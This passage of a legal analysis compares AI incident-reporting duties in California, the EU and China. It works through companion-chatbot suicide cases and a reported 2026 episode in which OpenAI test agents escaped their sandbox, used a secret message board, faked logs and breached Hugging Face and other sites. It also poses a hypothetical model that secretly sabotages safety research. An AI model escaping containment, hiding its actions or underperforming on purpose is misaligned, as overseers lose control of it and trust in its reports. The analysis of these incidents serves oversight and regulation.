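California regulates these conversations through a different law, SB 243, enacted in 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The man's case would not appear in those figures if the chatbot never referred him to crisis services.

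### China's 2026 rules on human-like AI

China's rules for companion chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued them on 10 April. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as an AI girlfriend or a companion for the elderly.

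The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and similar services (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026), as long as these don't involve continuing emotional interaction. But a man who tells a work assistant about his despair every evening for four months is arguably having that kind of interaction. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures' definitions need refining, and that the standard for deciding which users are vulnerable is too simple and should take mental condition into account. The measures have special protections for minors and the elderly, but a depressed man of 35 belongs to neither group.

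If the measures apply, Article 13 requires the provider to act while the user is still alive. When a user shows extreme emotions, the service must promptly generate calming content and encourage him to seek help. When he is clearly about to harm himself, the provider must intervene and promptly contact his guardian or emergency contact. In this example, the chatbot should have prompted the company to contact the user's sister, but it did not.

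None of this involves telling the government. When a provider discovers a major safety risk in its service, Article 24 requires it to keep records and take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service, but the article doesn't mention a report.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 was stricter and included two requirements that were dropped from the final version. A provider that discovered major safety hazards involving a user would have had to restrict or suspend the service to that user, keep records and report to the authorities. A human would also have had to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide.

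Privacy is a possible reason for dropping the report. It would have alerted the authorities to a living person in distress, and people who expect that may stop confiding in anyone, including a chatbot that might have advised them to see a doctor. But the final measures contain no duty to report deaths, though they could have kept one that didn't require naming the user.

The authorities might still learn about the death in two ways. First, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial branch of the CAC when its service poses a risk that may affect national security, the public interest or the like. The assessment must cover how the provider identifies and responds to users in extreme situations, and how it has corrected major safety problems. The draft also required an assessment for risks to the lawful rights of individuals, which would have fitted one man's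 death better. Under the final wording, the duty applies only if the provider decides that his death reveals a wider danger. Second, the provincial branch can order an assessment, but it would first need a reason to do so.

The other way is through the 2023 measures, which Latham & Watkins say continue to apply alongside the new ones. Article 8 of the 2026 measures prohibits content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide, so any such content the chatbot generated was illegal. Article 14 of the 2023 measures requires providers to report illegal content they discover. The company would therefore probably have to report the conversations, though it wouldn't necessarily have to mention that the user had died.

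This route depends on what the chatbot said. The 2026 measures also prohibit flattering users into emotional dependence, but they class this as a prohibited activity, not prohibited content. If the chatbot never mentioned suicide but made the man so dependent that he stopped seeing his friends, Article 14 might not apply, even if the dependence contributed to his death. A wrong answer about heart medication raises a similar problem. The 2023 measures require services not to endanger people's physical or mental health, but calling every medical error illegal content is a stretch.

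### What the three laws protect

A provider in China must report prohibited content even if it harmed nobody, but may not have to report a user's death. The reverse is true in the EU, and California's SB 53 covers neither event. These differences fit a simple account in which China's rules protect public order and state control of information, the EU's protect people from a list of harms, and California's guard against catastrophe.

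The maximum fine is also higher for an operator that fails to report prohibited information, reaching RMB 10 million in the worst cases. A provider that breaks the 2026 measures and thereby harms someone's life or health faces a fine of RMB 100,000 to RMB 200,000 (about $14,000 to $28,000), a maximum one-fiftieth as large. The two fines aren't fully comparable, because the smaller one applies only where no other law sets a penalty, and the provider could also be ordered to stop the service.

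But some of China's reporting duties have little to do with controlling speech. Its cybersecurity measures require reports of power cuts, leaks of personal information and losses above RMB 5 million. The duty to contact a suicidal user's family could save that user's life, while a report to Brussels ten days after the death can help only other users. Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares the Chinese draft with companion chatbot laws in New York and California and finds that the American laws leave most choices to users and intervene only in extremes such as suicide. The Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable from the start. Protecting users can be hard to separate from controlling what they read, because Article 8 of the final measures bans encouraging suicide in the same list as promoting "historical nihilism" (roughly, questioning the Party's version of history).

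The EU's list also covers harms other than physical injury and property damage, such as the invented criminal records. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, but a single injury is enough to trigger reporting if it results from the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of the model.

The EU's duty and SB 53 also depend on the model's size, and many companion apps could run on a model too small for either to cover. If the man in Lyon had used an app with its own small model, the app's developer would probably have had no duty under the AI Act to report his death. China's generative AI measures have no size threshold, so the provider of even the smallest public chatbot has to report the forbidden sentence.

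## The Hugging Face breach: loss of control without physical harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment without permission and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They injured nobody. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 didn't require a report. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act obliged it to.

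### What happened, and who disclosed it

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable unreleased model. The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in to get them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

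The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

The known damage is modest by comparison. The agents compromised some of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). In July it was unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), reports that they stole no customer data. Another AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), reports that they also breached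 four other platforms.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It published an account on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

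OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigate. They could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The public therefore knows a good deal about what the agents did but much less about how OpenAI handled the incident.

### Three California categories that require harm

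SB 53's categories for model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, so neither applies, even though OpenAI seems to have lost control of its agents when 700 of them attacked a company they had no instructions to attack.

The catastrophic risk category fits the agents' conduct better, because it covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents appear to have done both, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if a smaller loss can count when the underlying risk was catastrophic, someone would have to show that the test created a foreseeable and material risk of $1 billion in damage.

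That leaves deception, the only category that doesn't require harm.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

In July, Arnold and Llerena examined each element of the deception category and found uncertainty about every one. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as using deceptive techniques against their developer. Alternatively, they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. No public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

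METR's findings, published in late August, considerably strengthen the case for deception. Developers rely on activity logs to see what their agents have done, so an agent that falsifies its log is doing more than taking a shortcut. OpenAI could still argue that the false entries were meant to improve a test score. In that case the agents deceived the test's grader, and it is debatable whether a grader is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

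SB 53's exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena note that, as far as they know, the test wasn't designed to involve an attack on a real company.

An earlier case at Anthropic is more borderline. A researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further and reached the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape but not for deception, so if the model had hidden the extra steps from Anthropic, the exception arguably wouldn't have covered that deception.

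Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to satisfy is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They reason that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in its abilities. An incident with limited financial harm and no injuries also falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

One can reasonably reply that SB 53 itself lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and that both happened outside a laboratory in this breach. Falsified logs add to the danger because they could delay discovery of a more harmful attack. OpenAI could answer that Hugging Face caught the agents quickly, which suggests that ordinary defences still work. The evidence favours reporting more than it did in July, but a court could decide either way.

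Cal OES took a firmer view. At the Assembly hearing on 10 August, its deputy director Jonathan Snow said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR published its findings about two weeks later, so his statement doesn't settle whether the faked logs change that assessment. It also probably doesn't bind the Attorney General, the only official who can sue a developer for failing to report.

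If the breach was reportable and OpenAI had discovered it by 21 July, when it announced the breach, the report was due by 5 August. OpenAI's public statements already contained more than SB 53 requires in a report, although OpenAI could choose what to include in them.

### Investigations under other laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. If Cal OES is right about the threshold, he can't fine OpenAI for failing to file an incident report. He could instead look for a violation of OpenAI's published safety framework, which SB 53 lets him enforce, or use a law unrelated to AI.

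California's computer crime law might apply. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under it in San Francisco, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, Axios reported.

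These investigations can uncover far more than a report to Cal OES would contain, but the authorities must already know that something happened. Here they knew because Hugging Face noticed the intruders. The day before OpenAI accepted responsibility, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That escape seems to have harmed nobody, and it might never have become public without OpenAI's disclosure.

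### What OpenAI had to tell the EU

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic also informed EU officials about unauthorised cyber activity by its own systems. OpenAI's notification doesn't prove that it had a legal duty to notify, because a company under that much public scrutiny had good reason to contact the regulator even without one.

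Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. They are right that this case should not be treated as a precedent for every escaped agent. OpenAI's duty to report depends on what harm the breach caused, what OpenAI promised in the Code of Practice, and which models were involved.

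The case for a reporting duty is weakest on harm. The breach caused no known death or illness. Hugging Face isn't obviously critical infrastructure, and it contained the attack, so any disruption was probably reversible. Its property doesn't seem to have suffered the kind of lasting damage described in the European Commission's draft guidance.

A better argument for treating the breach as a serious incident is that it infringed fundamental rights. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the breach affected customers in the EU. Under EU data protection law, unauthorised access to personal data can be a breach even if the intruder copies nothing. But the Commission looks for significant interference with rights on a large scale, and a brief intrusion in which nobody took customer data might not qualify.

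The OECD's incident monitor classed the breach as an AI incident because a malfunction led directly to a cyberattack on Hugging Face's infrastructure. The AI Act's infrastructure category is much narrower, so the OECD's classification has little bearing on OpenAI's legal duty to report.

OpenAI's commitments under the Code are much clearer. Signatories, including OpenAI, have five days to report their model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code lists cyberattacks as an example. The date OpenAI learned of its models' role is disputed, but if it was 21 July, the report was due by 26 July. On a strict reading of the Act, the Code arguably can't make a harmless breach reportable, but a signatory that relied on this argument would be going back on its commitment.

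The breach also happened shortly before the Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55, although the duty itself already applied.

### Released and unreleased models

This assumes that the Act applies to a test inside a developer's own laboratory. According to MLex (2026), the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of AI systems and models that a company hasn't placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (SpringLex, *Preamble Recitals*). A developer can therefore argue that the Act exempts the testing of an unreleased model, and that Article 55 doesn't yet cover such a model.

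Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of the testing exemption in Article 2(8). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considers it a stretch to claim that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped from a test.

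*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

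The comparison is a good argument for regulating escaped models, but it has a problem as a reading of the Act, because the exemption depends on whether a company has released the model, not on where the model does damage. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. In his view, experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers reach before a developer releases a model.

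The Commission could argue more carefully that the Act exempts testing, and that breaking into Hugging Face was not part of the test. The exemption might then cover what the agents did inside the test environment but not what they did afterwards. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion doesn't fit an escape very well. It suggests a trial that a developer chooses to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not choose to run one.

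Even if the Commission wins on the exemption, the definition of a general-purpose model remains a problem for it. A model that a company has used only for research before release seems to fall outside that definition, no matter which systems its agents reach. The Commission's lifecycle argument is weak for a model that the developer tests and then abandons. It works best for a model that eventually goes on sale, because the developer then has to account for how it managed risks from the start of training.

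OpenAI's position in the Hugging Face case is weaker because its agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model had been released and was available in Europe, and that its provider had a duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. An exemption for models not yet on the market doesn't naturally cover further tests of a model that is already on it.

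OpenAI might reply that it was testing a different version, with the usual safety filters switched off. That argument seems weak if the filters were separate from the model, because removing them wouldn't turn it into a new one. OpenAI might also say that the unreleased model did most of the damage. But the Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect contributions, and a reasonable suspicion is enough under the Code. OpenAI would need strong evidence to show that GPT-5.6 Sol made no difference.

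A released model was involved partly by luck. If OpenAI had used only the unreleased model, the attack could have been identical, but the legal case for reporting it could have been much weaker. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Google's duties under the Act could depend more on whether it had already released that model than on what the model did to the companies.

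This gives developers a perverse advantage if they test their newest models separately from their released ones. Arnold and Llerena expect the models companies use internally to be more capable than those they sell, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards. On a narrow reading of the Act, the AI Office would have the least right to hear about the models most able to break into other companies' systems.

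SB 53 avoids this problem because it covers a company as soon as it begins training a sufficiently large model. The Hugging Face breach was hard to fit under the California law because it caused no physical harm. If an unreleased model escaped and injured one person, the California law would clearly apply, while the EU would still have to resolve the dispute over testing.

### The AI Office's requests for information

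The AI Office began questioning developers while these arguments were still unsettled. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their obligations under Article 55.

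Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports. They covered the following topics:

- security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of
- independent testing by outsiders
- how companies monitor the use of their models after release

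Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had also asked about copyright and that Virkkunen didn't name the companies.

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. The same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The experts warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

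On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation into both companies. The requests to them concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the office was still questioning the companies in late November.

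The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law. It can use a request for information to find out and, unlike under the reporting duty, the AI Office can ask how a company contains its models without first proving that an escape was a serious incident. If a company refuses to answer, arguing that the Act doesn't cover testing, the Commission will have to defend its interpretation, possibly in court.

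Requesting information is still a poor replacement for receiving a report, because the AI Office has to know enough to ask and then depends largely on the company's own account. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident. The AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model, but testing the model months later may not show what its agents did in July or who at the company noticed.

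It is also unclear how severe an incident must be to require a report, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes in covering an earlier incident that OpenAI did not formally report. A company that reports one escape but not another may be hiding something, or it may be unsure what the Act requires.

### If the developer and the victim were Chinese

China's cybersecurity reporting measures would treat the same events differently because they regulate network operators, not AI models. It makes no difference whether a company has released the model that broke into a network. The harder questions are how much damage the break-in did and which operator would have to report it.

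Suppose a developer in Beijing is testing agents, and the agents break into a model-sharing platform in Hangzhou. The platform detects them at 9 a.m. on a Saturday. A cyberattack that compromises live systems is clearly a cybersecurity incident if it has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. If the damage is at least relatively major, the platform must report to the Zhejiang branch of the CAC by 1 p.m. that day.

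These examples show how the grade would change with the damage, leaving aside the measures' catch-all for serious threats:

| Damage to the platform | Grade | Must the platform report? |
|---|---|---|
| RMB 2 million in direct losses, with no data leak or wider disruption | Ordinary | No |
| RMB 8 million in direct losses | Relatively major | Yes, within 4 hours |
| Leak of 12 million people's personal information | Major | Yes, within 4 hours |
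| RMB 150 million in direct losses | Particularly major | Yes, within 4 hours |

An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably belong in one of the first two rows. If nobody took customer data, the grade might depend on the platform's costs for investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems, and on whether the CAC counted those costs as direct losses. The platform would be unlikely to know the total within a few hours.

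The catch-all could require a report even if the losses were small. Many companies download models from such a platform, so an intruder who tampered with the files could harm all of them. A regulator could plausibly call that a relatively serious threat to the public interest, and the platform would be wise to report on that basis. It should also tell the police, because it has strong reason to suspect a crime.

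A Chinese platform wouldn't need to know who was responsible for a breach before reporting it. It could first report the time, the affected systems and the incident's apparent grade, then add leads about the attacker later. The Chinese authorities might therefore have the victim's evidence days before the developer recognised that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face also reported its breach to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, but a Chinese platform would have only four hours to tell the regulator if the incident was serious enough.

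The developer's own duty is less certain. Its agents escaped its test environment, which might count as an incident on its own network. But if they left its data intact and its systems running, the damage there would almost certainly be below the reporting thresholds. The serious harm happened in Hangzhou, and the measures don't specify whether an operator must report damage it causes to someone else's network.

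The CAC could argue that a developer whose agent deletes a shop's records was providing a service to the shop, but the developer in Beijing was providing nothing to the platform. The developer's best argument is that the platform suffered the incident and should report it. The CAC could reply that the attack began on the developer's network and that only the developer could explain it. The wording does not clearly support two reports, but a developer that stayed silent after recognising the agents as its own would be taking a large risk for little benefit.

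If the victim were abroad, there might be no report. A foreign platform that operates no network and provides no services in China has no duty under the measures. The developer could argue that the attack had no noticeable effect on China's society or economy, although the national security catch-all might apply if the break-in caused a diplomatic dispute. Conversely, the EU's AI Office takes an interest in what an American company's agents do to customers in Europe.

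China's rule on software vulnerabilities might require a third company to file a report. If the agents had exploited an unknown flaw in a software product, its maker would have two days after learning of the flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That report would help other users of the product, but it might not mention that an AI agent had found the flaw.

### An AI model that hides poor work

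Some failures happen entirely within the developer's own systems. Suppose a developer uses its most capable model for safety research, and the model secretly sabotages the research by abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. Staff compare its results on similar coding tasks and find that it does noticeably worse on those described as safety research.

This model pretends to cooperate, and the developer's monitors mostly miss what it is doing. If it openly refused, the developer could give the work to somebody else.

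The EU's duty to report serious incidents almost certainly doesn't apply, because disappointing research causes none of the four harms. The Code's five-day deadline doesn't apply either, because there was no cybersecurity breach. A signatory of the Code might still have to update its Model Report if hidden underperformance materially undermines its explanation of why the model's risks are acceptable.

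In China, a developer with the same problem would have nothing to report under the cybersecurity measures, even if it lost months of research. The model damages no network or data, and a made-up excuse about a coding task isn't prohibited content.

California is the only one of the three jurisdictions where an incident report is a serious possibility. The model deceives its own developer by inventing obstacles. If staff first notice this behaviour during ordinary work, the evaluation exception doesn't cover what they saw, even if it covers the comparison they make later.

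It is less clear that the deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model may do poor work to avoid a task without trying to defeat the monitors, even if they fail to catch it. However, if the research was supposed to produce better monitors, quietly doing it badly would leave the developer with weaker ones. The developer would also have to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Poor results on coding tasks could contribute to that risk if the company relies on AI for its safety research, because it could end up trusting safeguards that don't work.

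The developer could reasonably conclude that it had no incident to report. If it is a large developer, it should still include the finding in its confidential summaries to Cal OES, because it could hardly assess the risk from internal use honestly without mentioning a model that secretly does poor safety research.

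## Incidents discovered late: when the deadline starts

OpenAI's agents were misusing other organisations' websites in May 2026, two months before they broke into Hugging Face, but the public found out only in September. Applying a deadline of five or 15 days in such a case requires settling which day to count from. That depends on what the developer knew and when, and the three sets of rules differ on what it has to know before the deadline starts.

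### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share Ruby code. On 12 May its security team noticed hundreds of malicious packages arriving, and team member Maciej Mensfeld announced on social media that the registry had paused sign-ups. The pause lasted four days, and RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The staff knew they were under attack but did not know who was responsible.

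On 11 September, three outside researchers named OpenAI's agents as the likely attackers. The software developer Willison (2026) summarises their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or fake email address, and the code looked AI-written. The packages also used the same tricks to collect files as agents that OpenAI had already admitted were its own. Some tried to steal API keys, the codes that let one program log in to another, through a flaw that RubyGems patched in July. It is unclear whether any succeeded.

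OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but told AFP that they had sought internet access only for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. It also said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws, Euractiv reported. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that on 15 September the company was still looking into the researchers' findings. OpenAI is right that at least some of the material was public, since many of the packages were collecting data from British government websites. But it is hard to call the tasks harmless when the registry had to turn away new users for four days.

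On 18 September, Euractiv reported that the European Commission had confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The confirmation is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law, because the Commission would first have to show that the incident was serious enough to report.

The agents OpenAI had already admitted to were on DSEwiki, a German-language site for software developers. They began using it as a message board in May, when it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly.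 This suggests that it already knew about the episode, but doesn't show when it found out. OpenAI didn't report the episode to the AI Office either.

In early September the Commission warned AI developers to take reporting safety incidents seriously. OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting on 16 September and disclosed more cases of its models acting unexpectedly. Euractiv suggests the company interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly, because the only incident it is known to have reported, the Hugging Face breach, is also the worst.

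### The Anthropic and Meta disclosures

Anthropic and Meta announced breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic's Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. A Meta system had also gained unauthorised access to live systems outside the company.

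Both companies made the news public themselves, so they may have discovered the breaches themselves too. But the accounts in Mission Local and The Next Web don't settle that or give the date when either company first knew. Without that date, nobody outside the companies can calculate when a report was due.

| Incident | Who made it public | Developer knew by | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
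| RubyGems, May | RubyGems announced the attack on 12 May; outside researchers linked it to OpenAI on 11 September | 12 September at the latest | None by 18 September |
| German wiki, May | Outside researchers, 4 September | 5 September at the latest | None by 18 September |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Anthropic, late July | Late July at the latest | It informed EU officials, but it is unclear whether it filed a formal report |
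| Meta | Meta, days after OpenAI's announcement | The date of its announcement at the latest | Unclear |

Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Unless it has joined since, it only has to meet the AI Act's duty to report "without undue delay", not the Code's five-day deadline. According to Mission Local, California's SB 53 didn't cover the wiki, Anthropic or Meta incidents.

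GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Confidential reports may exist, but the Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed none for RubyGems or the wiki.

### What the company has to know

Under the Code, the deadline runs from the day signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". OpenAI could therefore have read news stories about RubyGems in May without starting the five-day deadline, as long as it didn't know that its own agents were responsible.

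The Code requires less proof that the model caused the harm. A signatory must report an incident if it has established that link or suspects it "with reasonable likelihood". The better reading is that a reasonable suspicion also starts the deadline. Otherwise, a company could claim that it suspected its model but was not yet "aware" of the model's involvement. The words about suspicion would then have almost no effect, since a company that waited for certainty would never have to report a suspicion.

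The AI Act's separate duty for high-risk systems has a different starting point. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The 15 days can also start when the company using the system becomes aware of the incident, whereas under the Code only the signatory's own knowledge can start the deadline.

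In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". This means discovering everything that makes the event a critical safety incident, including any injury the category requires. If a developer learns on 1 June that an agent has escaped and on 20 June that the agent injured someone, the 15 days would probably run from 20 June, because until then the developer knew only about the escape.

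Under SB 53, the deadline can start before the developer has reached a legal conclusion. "Discovering" most naturally refers to facts, and a company could otherwise delay its report indefinitely by not asking its lawyers. The law also has a rule for a developer that "discovers information about" an incident after its first report, so the legislature evidently expected companies to file before they knew everything.

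China's measures depend least on attribution. They require operators to report incidents when they occur, and the law firm Zhong Lun puts the limit for most companies at four hours "after detection". That reading is the only workable one, because a deadline that ran from the incident itself would often expire before anyone noticed a problem. The operator has to detect harm to a network or its data, but it doesn't have to know who or what caused it. RubyGems' staff knew about the harm on 12 May. If the registry had been Chinese and the damage severe enough, it would have had to report that day, while OpenAI's deadline under the Code might not have started until September.

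### Alerts, suspicions and confirmed findings

Developers usually learn about an incident in stages. Typically, a monitoring program raises an alert, an engineer reviews it and suspects an incident, and an investigation confirms the suspicion days or weeks later.

An automated alert that nobody has read probably doesn't make a company aware of an incident under the Code. Most alerts are false alarms, and an alert about a stolen password may not show that a model used it. EU regulators take a similar approach to data breaches. Under their guidance, a company becomes aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and it may first investigate briefly. The investigation has to start promptly, so a company couldn't extend its deadline by ignoring an alert for three weeks.

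Whether an automated alert starts the deadline matters more in China, where the deadline can be as short as four hours. If a monitoring program detects an intrusion at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and an engineer reads the alert at 9 a.m., the four hours may already have ended at 6 a.m. The company could argue that it detected the incident only when the engineer read the alert, but a regulator might not accept this from a company that bought the software to detect incidents. Operators can file the basic facts first, so it is safer to have someone on duty at all hours who can send them.

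Under the Code, an engineer's reasonable suspicion is enough to start the deadline. For example, if a log shows that an attack on another company came from servers running the developer's tests, the developer should start counting, even though an outsider might have hijacked those servers. In California the same suspicion is weaker grounds for starting the deadline, because "discovering" something usually means more than suspecting it. But a developer that has both the log and a victim's report of an injury would be reading "discover" too narrowly if it waited for a finished root cause analysis.

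It is harder to say when the deadline starts if one team knows about an incident and the rest of the company doesn't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the message board. OpenAI could argue that it became aware only when the responsible staff did.

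That argument would probably fail in California, where the Civil Code generally treats an employer as knowing what its employees know and ought to pass on. It should fail in the EU too, because signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise to have processes for tracking incidents, and a company shouldn't get more time because those processes failed. What the team knew in May is a separate issue. An agent that leaves messages for other agents is a worrying sign, but it isn't yet a cyberattack on another company.

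### A timeline from the first message to attribution

The Hugging Face breach is a good worked example because OpenAI has published a detailed chronology. The table is based on three assumptions: that the agents' conduct was reportable under all three sets of rules, which is doubtful; that the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applies; and that OpenAI is a network operator in China with a duty to report.

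| Possible starting point | EU Code, 5 days | California, 15 days | China, 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May: an agent leaves the first message for other agents | 17 May | 27 May | 12 May |
| Late May, counted from 31 May: a team sees the message board activity and internet access | 5 June | 15 June | 31 May |
| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage | 10 July | 20 July | 5 July |
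| 16 July: Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker | 21 July | 31 July | 16 July |
| 19 July: an alert flags suspicious activity at OpenAI | 24 July | 3 August | 19 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 25 July | 4 August | 20 July |

The Chinese deadlines fall on the day the incident is detected, unless it is detected after 8 p.m. If the EU report concerned an infringement of fundamental rights instead of a cybersecurity breach, the limit would be 15 days and the dates would match California's.

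The first three starting points can apply only to the agents' escape from their test environment, because the agents didn't run code on Hugging Face's servers until 11 July. The weakest of the three is 12 May, when an agent wrote the first message, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed it at the time.

The case for 5 July is stronger. By then the agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal server that supplied their software packages, and had overloaded it. The security team blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges and removed exposed passwords, and OpenAI then restarted the tests. If the team understood that agents had broken into the server, OpenAI arguably knew that its own model had carried out a cyberattack, though against OpenAI itself. A report would then have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The AI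 Office could hardly have stopped them in a day, but it could have asked why the tests were running again.

The best starting point for the deadline to report the breach of Hugging Face itself is 20 July. The announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI a reason to check its own systems but didn't identify the attacker. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, but OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, so its staff must already have suspected the agents of something, and a strict regulator might count from then. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, but counting from that date would give it an extra day to report.

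Late May to 20 July is 50 days, ten times the EU deadline. The choice of start date therefore matters far more than whether the law allows five days or 15.

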